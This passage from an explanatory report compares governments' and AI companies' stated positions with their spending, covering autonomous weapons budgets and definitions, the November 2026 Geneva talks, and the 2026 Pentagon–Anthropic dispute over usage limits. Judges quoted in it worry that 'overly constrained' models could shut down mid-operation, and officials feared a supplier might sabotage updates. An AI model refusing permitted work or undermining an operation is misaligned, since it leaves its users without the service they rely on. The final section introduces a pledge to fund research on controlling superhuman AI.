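The funding figures can still be usefully compared over time, and they commit a government to a specific claim. If a state declares that it has no defence programme, a defector or a leaked contract can later prove it wrong. But the forms supply no independent evidence, and Rappert and Gould found that officials had come to expect states to fill them in carelessly and as a ritual.

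### The dispute over checking, to 2026

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits. The George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would not catch a determined cheat but would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Officials told The New York Times that the administration made the decision partly to keep projects such as the bomblet secret.

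After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and presented Pentagon contracts as evidence. The Pentagon acknowledged spending about $200 million in Ukraine since 2005 on 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, and said the money was for securing dangerous organisms and detecting disease. The UN's disarmament chief said the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme there. In November 2022, only Russia and China voted for an investigation in the Security Council.

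The contracts were genuine, but they showed only that the Pentagon had paid for laboratory work. Moscow could base its accusation on American documents, as in 1977, because the United States published them. The US State Department, in turn, has judged in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes. Russia denies this, and its published budgets cannot settle the question because the military institutes remain closed.

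In December 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to discuss compliance, verification and other ways of strengthening the treaty. Two years later the group failed to agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. As of 2026 the Convention still has no inspectorate. The group's mandate can run until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

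Opponents of inspections argue that a small laboratory can hide or destroy the evidence quickly, so a clean report would create false confidence. Supporters answer that a large programme needs production plants, test ranges and thousands of staff, and that inspectors could ask why a supposed vaccine factory has them. Inspectors with a right to enter military sites and interview workers would have had a fair chance of exposing the Soviet programme, but they could easily have missed one the size of Roodeplaat.

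## Do military budgets contradict what states say about autonomous weapons?

The governments that ran secret biological weapons programmes hid their spending, but several governments now publicise what they spend on military drones and AI. With autonomous weapons, it is harder to establish what each government has promised not to do, because no treaty bans these weapons, governments disagree about how to define them, and the country with the largest published budget has never promised not to build them.

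### Where each country draws the line

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Governments have not agreed on that wording. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), the former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note that negotiators in Geneva took a decade to agree even on a rough characterisation.

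Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and that people using the same words may mean anything from a cruise missile to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic was partly about such a difference in terms. Some weapons with a degree of autonomy date from the 1980s, including the Patriot air defence missile and the Navy's close-in guns, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person.

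Whether military spending contradicts a state's position on autonomous weapons depends on the wording of that position. Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a ten-kilometre square for six hours and attack anything shaped like a tank. The operator doesn't approve each attack but can recall the drone at any time.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the patrol drone count? |
|---|---|---|
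| United States, 2012 and 2023 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Yes |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent and can choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight | No |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, acts without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of the target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No |

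If all three governments bought this drone, only the American government would have to call it an autonomous weapon, so its budget would look the most aggressive.

Software that helps people choose targets falls outside all three definitions. The Council on Foreign Relations article distinguishes the decision to start an operation, the process of choosing targets within it, and the use of a particular weapon. The Maven Smart System, a targeting aid that American forces used in their 2026 operations against Iran, belongs to the process of choosing targets. Money for Maven is therefore military AI spending but not spending on an autonomous weapon, though it may raise serious concerns about how carefully people check a machine's suggestions.

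### What the American directive requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgment before launch. They might satisfy the rule by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release the patrol drone, without approving any individual attack.

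The directive also requires realistic testing, training and legal review. Before most new autonomous weapons enter formal development, two under secretaries of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them. A similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships from incoming fire. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

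The directive does not forbid the United States to develop, buy or use autonomous weapons. It sets conditions, so a Pentagon that funds such a weapon and then reviews it is following its own rules. In 2013 the campaign group Human Rights Watch read the first version more strictly, describing it as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal, fully autonomous weapons, because senior officials would have to approve any exception. Anyone who accepted that reading would see each new budget line as a broken promise.

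A breach would be a missing or careless review, which no budget could show. The defence policy law for 2025 requires more useful evidence from the Pentagon, which must report to Congress until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations article linked to it as the source of the Pentagon's preferred term. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the definitions. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees, but not the public, within 30 days of any change to the directive. Congress may also write its own rules, since the Senate's draft defence policy bill for 2027 contains dozens of pages on how the Pentagon may use autonomous weapons and AI.

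### How the Pentagon describes basic research

Universities often receive the earliest funding for military autonomy, and the purpose of that funding is the hardest to determine. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied Pentagon agencies' calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They collected 9,292 Pentagon calls from the federal grants website and analysed the 7,187 documents in PDF format. They used software to search and group the texts, then read selected calls closely. The study therefore illustrates how officials framed research but doesn't measure how common each framing was.

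The 2024 call for a leading Pentagon fellowship quoted the official definition of basic research and invited "blue sky" ideas, but required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing suggested that the results could help aim artillery. Another call offered basic-research money for a network of battlefield devices and described a route to applied funding. Some calls hardly distinguished between basic and applied work. For example, the Air Force's munitions researchers asked for autonomous target recognition and for ways to pass a target automatically from surveillance sensors to a weapon.

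Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them think of their work as unconnected to war. Universities make similar distinctions. Carnegie Mellon University receives 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon, and its computer science school has classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university itself did not put weapons on it.

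The research calls are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted machines that could recognise targets long before it could buy them in quantity, but they were a poor guide to when the technology would arrive and how it would develop. In March 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched Mind's Eye, a programme to build a camera for uncrewed vehicles that could recognise actions such as a person leaving a building, explain its reasoning and predict what people would do next. In 2022 the agency was still asking for software that could recognise activities in video, but it now wanted the software to learn from a human analyst working alongside it. More than a decade after the 2010 call, machines had still not replaced the analyst.

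Officials also changed their minds about methods. In one 2018 call they complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several calls from the period barred applicants from using it. Within a few years AI appeared in calls for mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. A forecast based on the 2018 documents would have underestimated how much the Pentagon would soon want this technology.

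A call for proposals is also weaker evidence than a contract, because it describes what an agency hopes to fund. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the grants awarded would deepen their findings. They did not trace which projects later became weapons, so their work cannot show how often research leads to deployment.

### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

Replicator was the Pentagon's first prominent attempt to field cheap autonomous systems in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 and promised "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon put together about $500 million for 2024, partly by moving money from other programmes, and requested a similar sum for 2025. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, warned of immense technological and personnel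 challenges.

The programme missed its target. According to press reports in 2025, it had delivered hundreds of machines by the deadline, although the Pentagon kept many of the details secret. Official statements and funding had both pointed to thousands, so neither predicted the outcome better than the other. Many of the machines were also less autonomous than the programme's publicity suggested. One of the first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb whose operator watches a video feed, chooses the target and can call off the attack.

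In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, and most of the rest was for ships, submarines and ground vehicles. Software to connect them and make them more autonomous accounted for about $1.2 billion. A person may still fly a remotely operated aircraft and decide when it fires, so the section covered far more than autonomous weapons.

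The largest request was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a renamed home for Replicator within Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million for 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

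That comparison exaggerates the growth in American drone spending because it sets one small office's budget beside a request that covers the whole department. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and upkeep. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion of the request as follows.

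| Component | 2027 request | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand | $16.9bn | 31% | Uncrewed vehicles for air, land and sea |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4bn | 27% | Defences for more than 250 sites, interceptors, mobile protection |
| Contested logistics | $13.5bn | 25% | Supplying forces under threat |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5bn | 8% | Getting autonomous systems to work together |
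| Force generation | $4.3bn | 8% | Training, exercises and staff |

More than a quarter of the money would go to defending against drones. Only 8 per cent falls under a heading that mentions autonomy. That share is an unreliable measure of spending on weapons that choose their own targets, because drones can fly in formation and share data while a person approves every strike.

The 8 per cent could also be too low. The military might buy drones as ordinary remotely operated vehicles and later install software that lets them choose targets. Updating a thousand drones would cost very little compared with buying them, and an outsider who counted every drone correctly could still miss the change that made them autonomous weapons.

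It is equally hard to tell what stage the work has reached. DefenseScoop found the $54.6 billion in the Pentagon's research and development tables, but the largest component is for buying vehicles. The usual rule that research money is weak evidence of deployment would be misleading here, because much of the request would pay for equipment that goes straight to the forces.

Congress has not yet provided any of the requested money. Nearly all of it is one-off funding that depends on a reconciliation bill, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some legislators dislike the arrangement. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials in April that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or an emergency request instead. By early September Congress had passed neither a defence policy bill nor a defence spending bill for 2027. The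 only sum Congress is known to have provided for this group is the $225.9 million for 2026. The share the group has spent is not public, and DefenseScoop described officials as "tight-lipped" about its progress.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Organisational changes can be better evidence of intent than a budget request that Congress may refuse. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, under a four-star officer. It is meant to combine buying with operations so that troops and engineers can adapt drones quickly. Hegseth also promised new military career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

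The Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation for the Autonomous Warfare Command and aims to establish it by 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for this. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that told the team to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon might therefore be able to set up a more limited command even if Congress votes against it.

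Outsiders could have anticipated the command, because the Senate Armed Services Committee had already included permission for a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" in its defence policy bill, completed in June. The same draft contains the detailed limits on autonomous weapons, so the committee was preparing to both expand and restrict their use.

Careers and command structures are hard to reverse, since officers who train as drone specialists will expect jobs and promotion, so they are good evidence that uncrewed systems will have a large place in the American military in the 2030s. They are weaker evidence about how much freedom those systems will have to choose targets, which the announcement does not settle. American policy and spending do not conflict here. The Pentagon says it wants autonomous systems in large numbers, its directive permits them, and it has asked for the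 money.

### Britain's promise about a weapon nobody has

British ministers and officials have said for years that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. In November 2018 the campaign group Drone Wars UK compared that statement with military research contracts and trials, and concluded that the Ministry of Defence was funding technology that could lead to drones that choose their own targets. The ministry replied that its weapons would always be under human control.

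The best-known project in the collection was Taranis, a stealthy uncrewed aircraft that BAE Systems built with other companies and the ministry. It first flew in 2013, and the programme had cost about £185 million by 2014. Engineers designed it to fly much of a mission by itself, with a human operator authorising any attack. Taranis never entered service, so anyone who took it as a sign that Britain would soon deploy such an aircraft would have been wrong, though the lessons may have informed later work.

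In 2025 the Royal Air Force introduced StormShroud, a drone developed through British research, which it calls an "autonomous collaborative platform". It carries equipment to jam enemy radar and has no weapons, so it isn't the kind of drone that critics feared. Anyone who counted contracts containing the word "autonomous" as steps towards killer robots would have included it.

Drone Wars UK was right that the official statement was misleading. Under the 2017 British definition, an autonomous system had to understand its commander's broader intent, which no existing machine could do. The spending was consistent with the promise only because the promise excluded almost nothing. A government could keep that promise while buying the patrol drone described above. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that Britain was out of step with most other governments and asked the government to change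 the definition.

Britain's later policy is more informative. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it would not accept weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase resembles the American standard and lets officials decide how much involvement each situation needs. In 2023 a second Lords committee asked for a workable definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined to adopt one. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended spending £1 billion or more on a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Such a network would speed up targeting whether people or machines made the final choice, so the amount recommended can't show whether Britain is following its 2022 policy.

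### China's support for a ban on use

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its delegates made clear that the ban would not cover development. On the same day, according to the analyst Elsa Kania, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. Critics saw hypocrisy in the timing, though the proposed ban would not have prohibited the contest.

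The Chinese definition weakened the offer further. A weapon had to meet all five conditions in the table, including that nobody could stop it once started and that it would kill regardless of circumstances. Few armies would want such a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to its owners as to the enemy, so China was offering to give up something it had little reason to buy. In a 2022 paper, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones that remain under human control, a distinction that would allow most of the systems other countries are developing.

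China publishes only a broad defence budget, so researchers have turned to purchase notices. In a 2021 study for CSET, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined more than 66,000 notices that military units and state defence companies published over about eight months in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, and other contracts covered surveillance, maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. The researchers estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they judged comparable to American spending.

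The sample covers only purchases the Chinese military was willing to make public. It leaves out secret contracts, which probably include some of the most sensitive weapons. Many notices give no price, so the annual total depends on assumptions about the missing prices. A contract for an "intelligent" vehicle may be for one that drives itself but can't fire, and with only 343 contracts, misclassifying a handful could change the results.

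In a 2025 CSET study with a larger sample, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 to find out who supplied the Chinese military. The winners included many civilian companies and universities as well as the large state defence firms. That finding matters for export controls, but it provides little evidence about whether any weapon can select its own targets. CSET researchers have also studied thousands of the military's published requests for proposals from the same two years, which show interest in AI for command, surveillance and targeting. A request is weaker evidence than an award because it comes earlier and the contract may never be awarded.

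Together, the notices are good evidence that China is developing and buying many of the parts of an autonomous weapon. They do not contradict its 2018 statement, because China never said it would refrain from developing or buying them. The notices are more useful to a forecaster than the statement, which is compatible with almost any programme.

### Governments whose words and budgets agree

Panama supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and its budget contains no programme to build them, because it abolished its army in the 1990s. Its spending matches its position, but Panama gives up almost nothing by supporting a treaty, so its example is weak evidence of what a country with a large arms industry would do.

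Russia resists new rules on autonomous weapons, and its actions are consistent with that position. In 2025 it set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Much of its military budget is secret, so outsiders can compare its statements with how it organises its forces more easily than with what it spends.

France and Germany are harder to classify. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, lists both among 50 states that called in October for treaty negotiations. Both have paid for uncrewed aircraft to accompany a planned European fighter. This spending doesn't contradict their call for a treaty as long as people keep control of the weapons, and a government that wants a treaty may reasonably keep developing permitted systems until there is one.

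### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The chair of an expert group said its mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to another United Nations transcript. A review conference in November then had to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations.

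The Irish-led group of 50 states wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and produce a draft treaty that year. Support seemed broad, though counts differ. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the highest figure, but JURIST describes those 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted more than 70 states that favoured starting negotiations.

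The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, however many members support it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, and the United Kingdom did not join the Irish statement, according to Bot Mutiny. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. As the final day ended, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

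In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft text was weakened overnight. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives a specific account of the wording. A proposed "protocol", which would have been legally binding, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

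The conference approved that version on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", since consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

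Neither the United States nor Russia promised restraint in Geneva, and a forecaster who listened to their diplomats would have expected both to keep buying uncrewed systems and to avoid legal limits on them. Their budgets added detail about scale and timing but did not reveal a hidden intention. If the Pentagon meets its own deadline, its Autonomous Warfare Command will start work in October 2027, more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish.

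## Did contracts foreshadow changes in AI companies' rules on military use?

Much of the AI the Pentagon uses comes from companies that publish their own rules on military use. Google and OpenAI have each dropped such a rule. Anthropic relaxed several restrictions but refused to drop the last two, and in 2026 the Pentagon stopped using its models. If money predicts conduct better than statements do, military contracts should have appeared before Google and OpenAI changed their rules, and Anthropic should have dropped its last two restrictions.

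### Google

In September 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google was a subcontractor, so searching the Pentagon's contract announcements for its name would not have revealed the work. Journalists reported it in March 2018, and thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

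An outsider who knew about Maven in 2017 would probably have predicted more such work, but the contract led to a ban. The contract was small for Google, reportedly worth at least $9 million, although managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Employees' objections mattered more than the money, and no spending record would have shown them in advance.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The second reason makes the withdrawal weaker evidence of restraint.

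Google then returned to government work through cloud computing. It won a share of a CIA contract in 2020 and, with Amazon, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government in 2021. In 2022 it set up a subsidiary to sell to American public bodies, and that December it joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Renting out storage and computing power did not obviously break the weapons pledge, but both have military as well as civilian uses, and Google could not easily know what every customer did with them.

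On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. In July Google received a Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million, and in December its Gemini model became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

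The cloud contracts were fairly good evidence that Google wanted military customers, but they did little to predict when it would change its rule. Google didn't drop the pledge until two years after the 2022 contract.

### OpenAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications as well as weapons development. There were earlier hints that the ban on military applications might not last. In June 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began offering OpenAI's models to US government agencies under Microsoft's own terms. In August OpenAI agreed to support a DARPA contest to find and repair software flaws. This work was defensive and its benefits were mainly civilian, and OpenAI was contributing technology rather than winning a large contract.

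On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its usage policy but kept the ban on weapons. It did not announce the removal, which The Intercept reported two days later. OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones, and made the $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in June 2025. In this case, the new wording gave outsiders almost a year's warning of the first big military partnership.

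In February 2026, on the day the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI reached another agreement, this one for classified work. Its published terms ban deliberate surveillance of US persons. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this limit leaves the department considerable freedom.

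Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's national security chief, who offered a technical reason for confidence. The chief said that the agreement allows use only through the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon needs to run its model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less reassuring for a weapon that stays connected or a model in a data centre that helps choose targets for other weapons. The executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned within days of the deal.

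### What Anthropic accepted and refused

Anthropic also adjusted its rules to win government work. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. In November it agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon and the data company Palantir.

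The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use.

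In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei didn't, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

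The government's argument was partly about who should make military decisions. Hegseth said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports connected this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A commander has good reason to avoid software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Michael later told reporters that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,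 2026).

Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic was trying to force its terms on the military, though the department would still have had to replace a model already built into its systems.

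### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March, and the company challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

The courts reached different results largely because the two laws define the risk differently. The older law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work.

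In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Officials had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but later argued that it might supply a sabotaged update. Michael also undercut the claim of danger when he emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

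On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing the challenge under the 2018 law, declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so the objection would apply equally to its replacements.

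On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges reasoned that even without a remote switch, the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military needs new versions. They rejected the free-speech claim because they believed the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deliberate subversion and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

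On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

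The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the outcome. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models, and that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google left, had switched months earlier. Maven's users now had OpenAI's and xAI's models. According to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the department had stopped using Claude by early October.

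### Which came first, the contract or the rule?

The table sets each decision about a rule beside a notable deal on either side of it. The gaps are in months.

| Decision | Earlier deal | Later deal |
|---|---|---|
| Google bans weapons work, June 2018 | Maven, September 2017 (9) | CIA cloud contract, November 2020 (29) |
| OpenAI drops its ban on military use, January 2024 | DARPA contest, August 2023 (5) | Anduril partnership, December 2024 (11) |
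| Anthropic makes exceptions for agencies, June 2024 | DARPA contest, August 2023 (10) | Palantir and Amazon partnership, November 2024 (5) |
| Google removes its weapons ban, February 2025 | Pentagon cloud contract, December 2022 (26) | Pentagon AI agreement, July 2025 (5) |
| Anthropic keeps its last two limits, February 2026 | Pentagon AI agreement, July 2025 (7) | None with the Pentagon, which removed Claude |

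For these companies, changes in published rules usually predicted new military business better than existing contracts predicted rule changes. Each time a company loosened its rules, a more directly military deal followed within a year. Anthropic and Google also supported the DARPA contest, so an outsider could not have used that support to predict which company would change its policy first, or by how much.

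This order makes commercial sense, because a company would be embarrassed to sign a contract that broke its own published rules. Talks with the customer may have begun before the rule changed, in which case a decision that outsiders could not see led to both the new wording and the contract. The clearance process may be an earlier clue. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting must have begun by about August 2024, and few companies would go through it unless they wanted classified work.

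Contracts can also change rules directly. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) describes how governments that depend on private experts control them through contracts that make payment conditional on obedience. Johansen and Kruck expect governments to impose strict, binding rules when technology is changing fast and rivalry with other states is intense. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" fits this pattern, although the Pentagon was trying to remove a supplier's restrictions. An outsider who saw the 2025 agreements as a source of pressure could have anticipated a dispute over the remaining limits, but not how each company would respond.

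Three companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and they are not independent cases. They compete for the same customers and staff, and OpenAI gained business when Anthropic lost it.

### Was Anthropic's word a better guide than its revenue?

A forecaster who considered only the money would have expected Anthropic to give up its two limits and sign. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Hegseth had also threatened the company's business with contractors and other agencies. Anthropic later told the court in California that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It knew of the threat when it refused, so the refusal was a costly signal.

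Anthropic may have lost less by refusing than it seemed. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen during the dispute, though Lin attributed the limited damage to her order suspending the measures. Some customers and employees may also have admired the refusal. The two courts disagreed about why Anthropic was penalized: the appeals court's view implies that the penalty followed from the limits themselves, while Lin's implies that much of it followed from defending them in public. If Lin was right, a quiet refusal might have done Anthropic far less harm.

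Anthropic's earlier statements were a worse guide to its other rules. Someone who relied on its 2024 position would not have expected it to permit offensive cyber operations by 2026. Contracts were the better guide to whether the military would use Claude in combat operations at all. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used Claude in the Maduro raid and in planning strikes on Iran, and the two limits ruled out neither use. Anthropic kept these limits, but that does not show it keeps every promise, since in the same month it weakened a commitment in its scaling policy, which governs the development of dangerous models.

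The evidence also covers only what Anthropic agreed to sell. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its refusal to change the contract does not show that the department obeyed the old one. The limit on weapons may not be permanent. Anthropic objects to domestic mass surveillance on principle, but its main objection to autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough, so it could drop that limit as its models improve without contradicting what it said in 2026.

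## Did AI companies fund the safety work they promised?

AI companies have also promised to put resources into making their models safe. Such promises should be easier to check than rules on military use, because the promise and the spending record concern the same thing. OpenAI made the clearest one in July 2023. The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committed 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a single problem, which was how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. A new Superalignment team would lead the work under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. (Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.)

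### What the Superalignment team received

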